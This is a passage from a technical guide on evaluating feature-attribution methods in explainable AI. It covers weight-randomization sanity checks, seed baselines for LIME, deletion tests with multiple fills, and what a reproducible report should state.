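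A method fails if its maps hardly change. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports this result for guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Such a map can resemble the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using anything the network learned.

A second version of the test checks whether the explanation depends on the relationship between images and labels, but it requires retraining the network from scratch on shuffled labels.

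An explanation method can be correct even if its explanations look similar after the model's weights are randomized. Suppose a linear model has two inputs, $x_1=10$ and $x_2=1$, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Input × gradient gives them scores of $10w_1$ and $w_2$, which are exactly their contributions to the output. If randomization draws both weights independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the first input gets the larger absolute score 94% of the time. The ranking barely responds to randomization because the first input is so much larger than the second.

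*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the test's results depend on the data. On its tasks with two objects, guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. A failure on one dataset is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but not enough on its own to reject it.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), maps from before and after randomization appeared more alike by Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, than by rank correlation. The low similarity is not enough to support the paper's claim that its maps show what the model uses, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also produce low similarity.

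When an explanation method is random, a test that randomizes the network's weights needs a baseline measurement of how similar two explanations of the trained network are when only the seed changes. If two LIME runs on the trained network have a rank correlation of 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 between explanations from before and after randomizing the weights is no evidence that the weights affect the explanation. LIME uses only the network's outputs, so the test is mainly useful for methods that use gradients, feature maps or attention weights.

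### Deletion with two fills and a query-only method

The deletion test should use at least two ways of filling the removed parts, because the fill can change which method does best, as it did for the wafer maps. The fills might be a constant colour and a blur for images, or the median and a value from a similar real row for tables.

Deleting the parts in random order, separately for each fill, gives a baseline for the explanation's score. For example, an explanation might score 0.30 with a constant colour, where random order scores 0.50, and 0.60 with a blur, where random order scores 0.61. Lower is better, so the explanation is much better than chance in the first test and barely better in the second. An explanation that beats random order by a clear margin with both fills has much stronger support.

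The next step is to compare the method with one that only queries the model, such as occlusion or RISE. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* recommends this as an occasional audit, since RISE is too slow to run on every image. If RISE finds regions whose removal changes the prediction and the faster method does not, the faster method is missing something the model uses. If neither does better than removing regions in random order, the model may rely on evidence spread across the whole image, or the fill that replaces the removed regions may be unsuitable.

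The deletion test favours RISE and occlusion, so a small advantage over a gradient or attention method is weak evidence that they are better. For LIME, which is also a query-only method, a more useful test is to change one top-ranked feature at a time to other realistic values and record the model's output.

### What to report

Someone else should be able to repeat the test from the report, which should state:

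- the model version, the output explained and how the inputs were chosen;
- the explanation package and its version, every setting (including defaults), the number of samples and the seeds;
- the number of runs per input, with separate results for selected features, order, signs and coefficient sizes;
- the chance level, the interval and whether it comes from resampling runs or inputs, and the scores of the worst inputs;
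- how agreement and the coefficients' standard deviations changed with more samples;
- the surrogate's R², if the method fits one;
- the results on known answers and after weight randomization;
- the deletion scores for each fill, with the scores for random order and for the query-only method.

A universal pass mark, such as a Jaccard index of 0.8, is not justified. The meaning of an index depends on the number of features, and a harmless tie can produce a low one. A fixed threshold could also encourage users to choose a needlessly wide kernel.

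The right requirement also depends on how people will use the explanation. When Patel replaced exact ages with age bands, the median rank correlation between the old and new SHAP explanations never fell below 0.979, but the score for age changed far more than it did between seeds. That change matters to someone comparing the size of age's effect with that of occupation, though someone who only wants to know the most important features can ignore it.

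It is better to set a requirement for the particular use before running the test. A lender that must give each rejected applicant one main reason might require the same top feature in at least 95% of runs. Establishing this would take at least 59 runs per applicant. If two features are tied for an applicant, the lender could give both as reasons instead of letting the random seed determine which one it gives.
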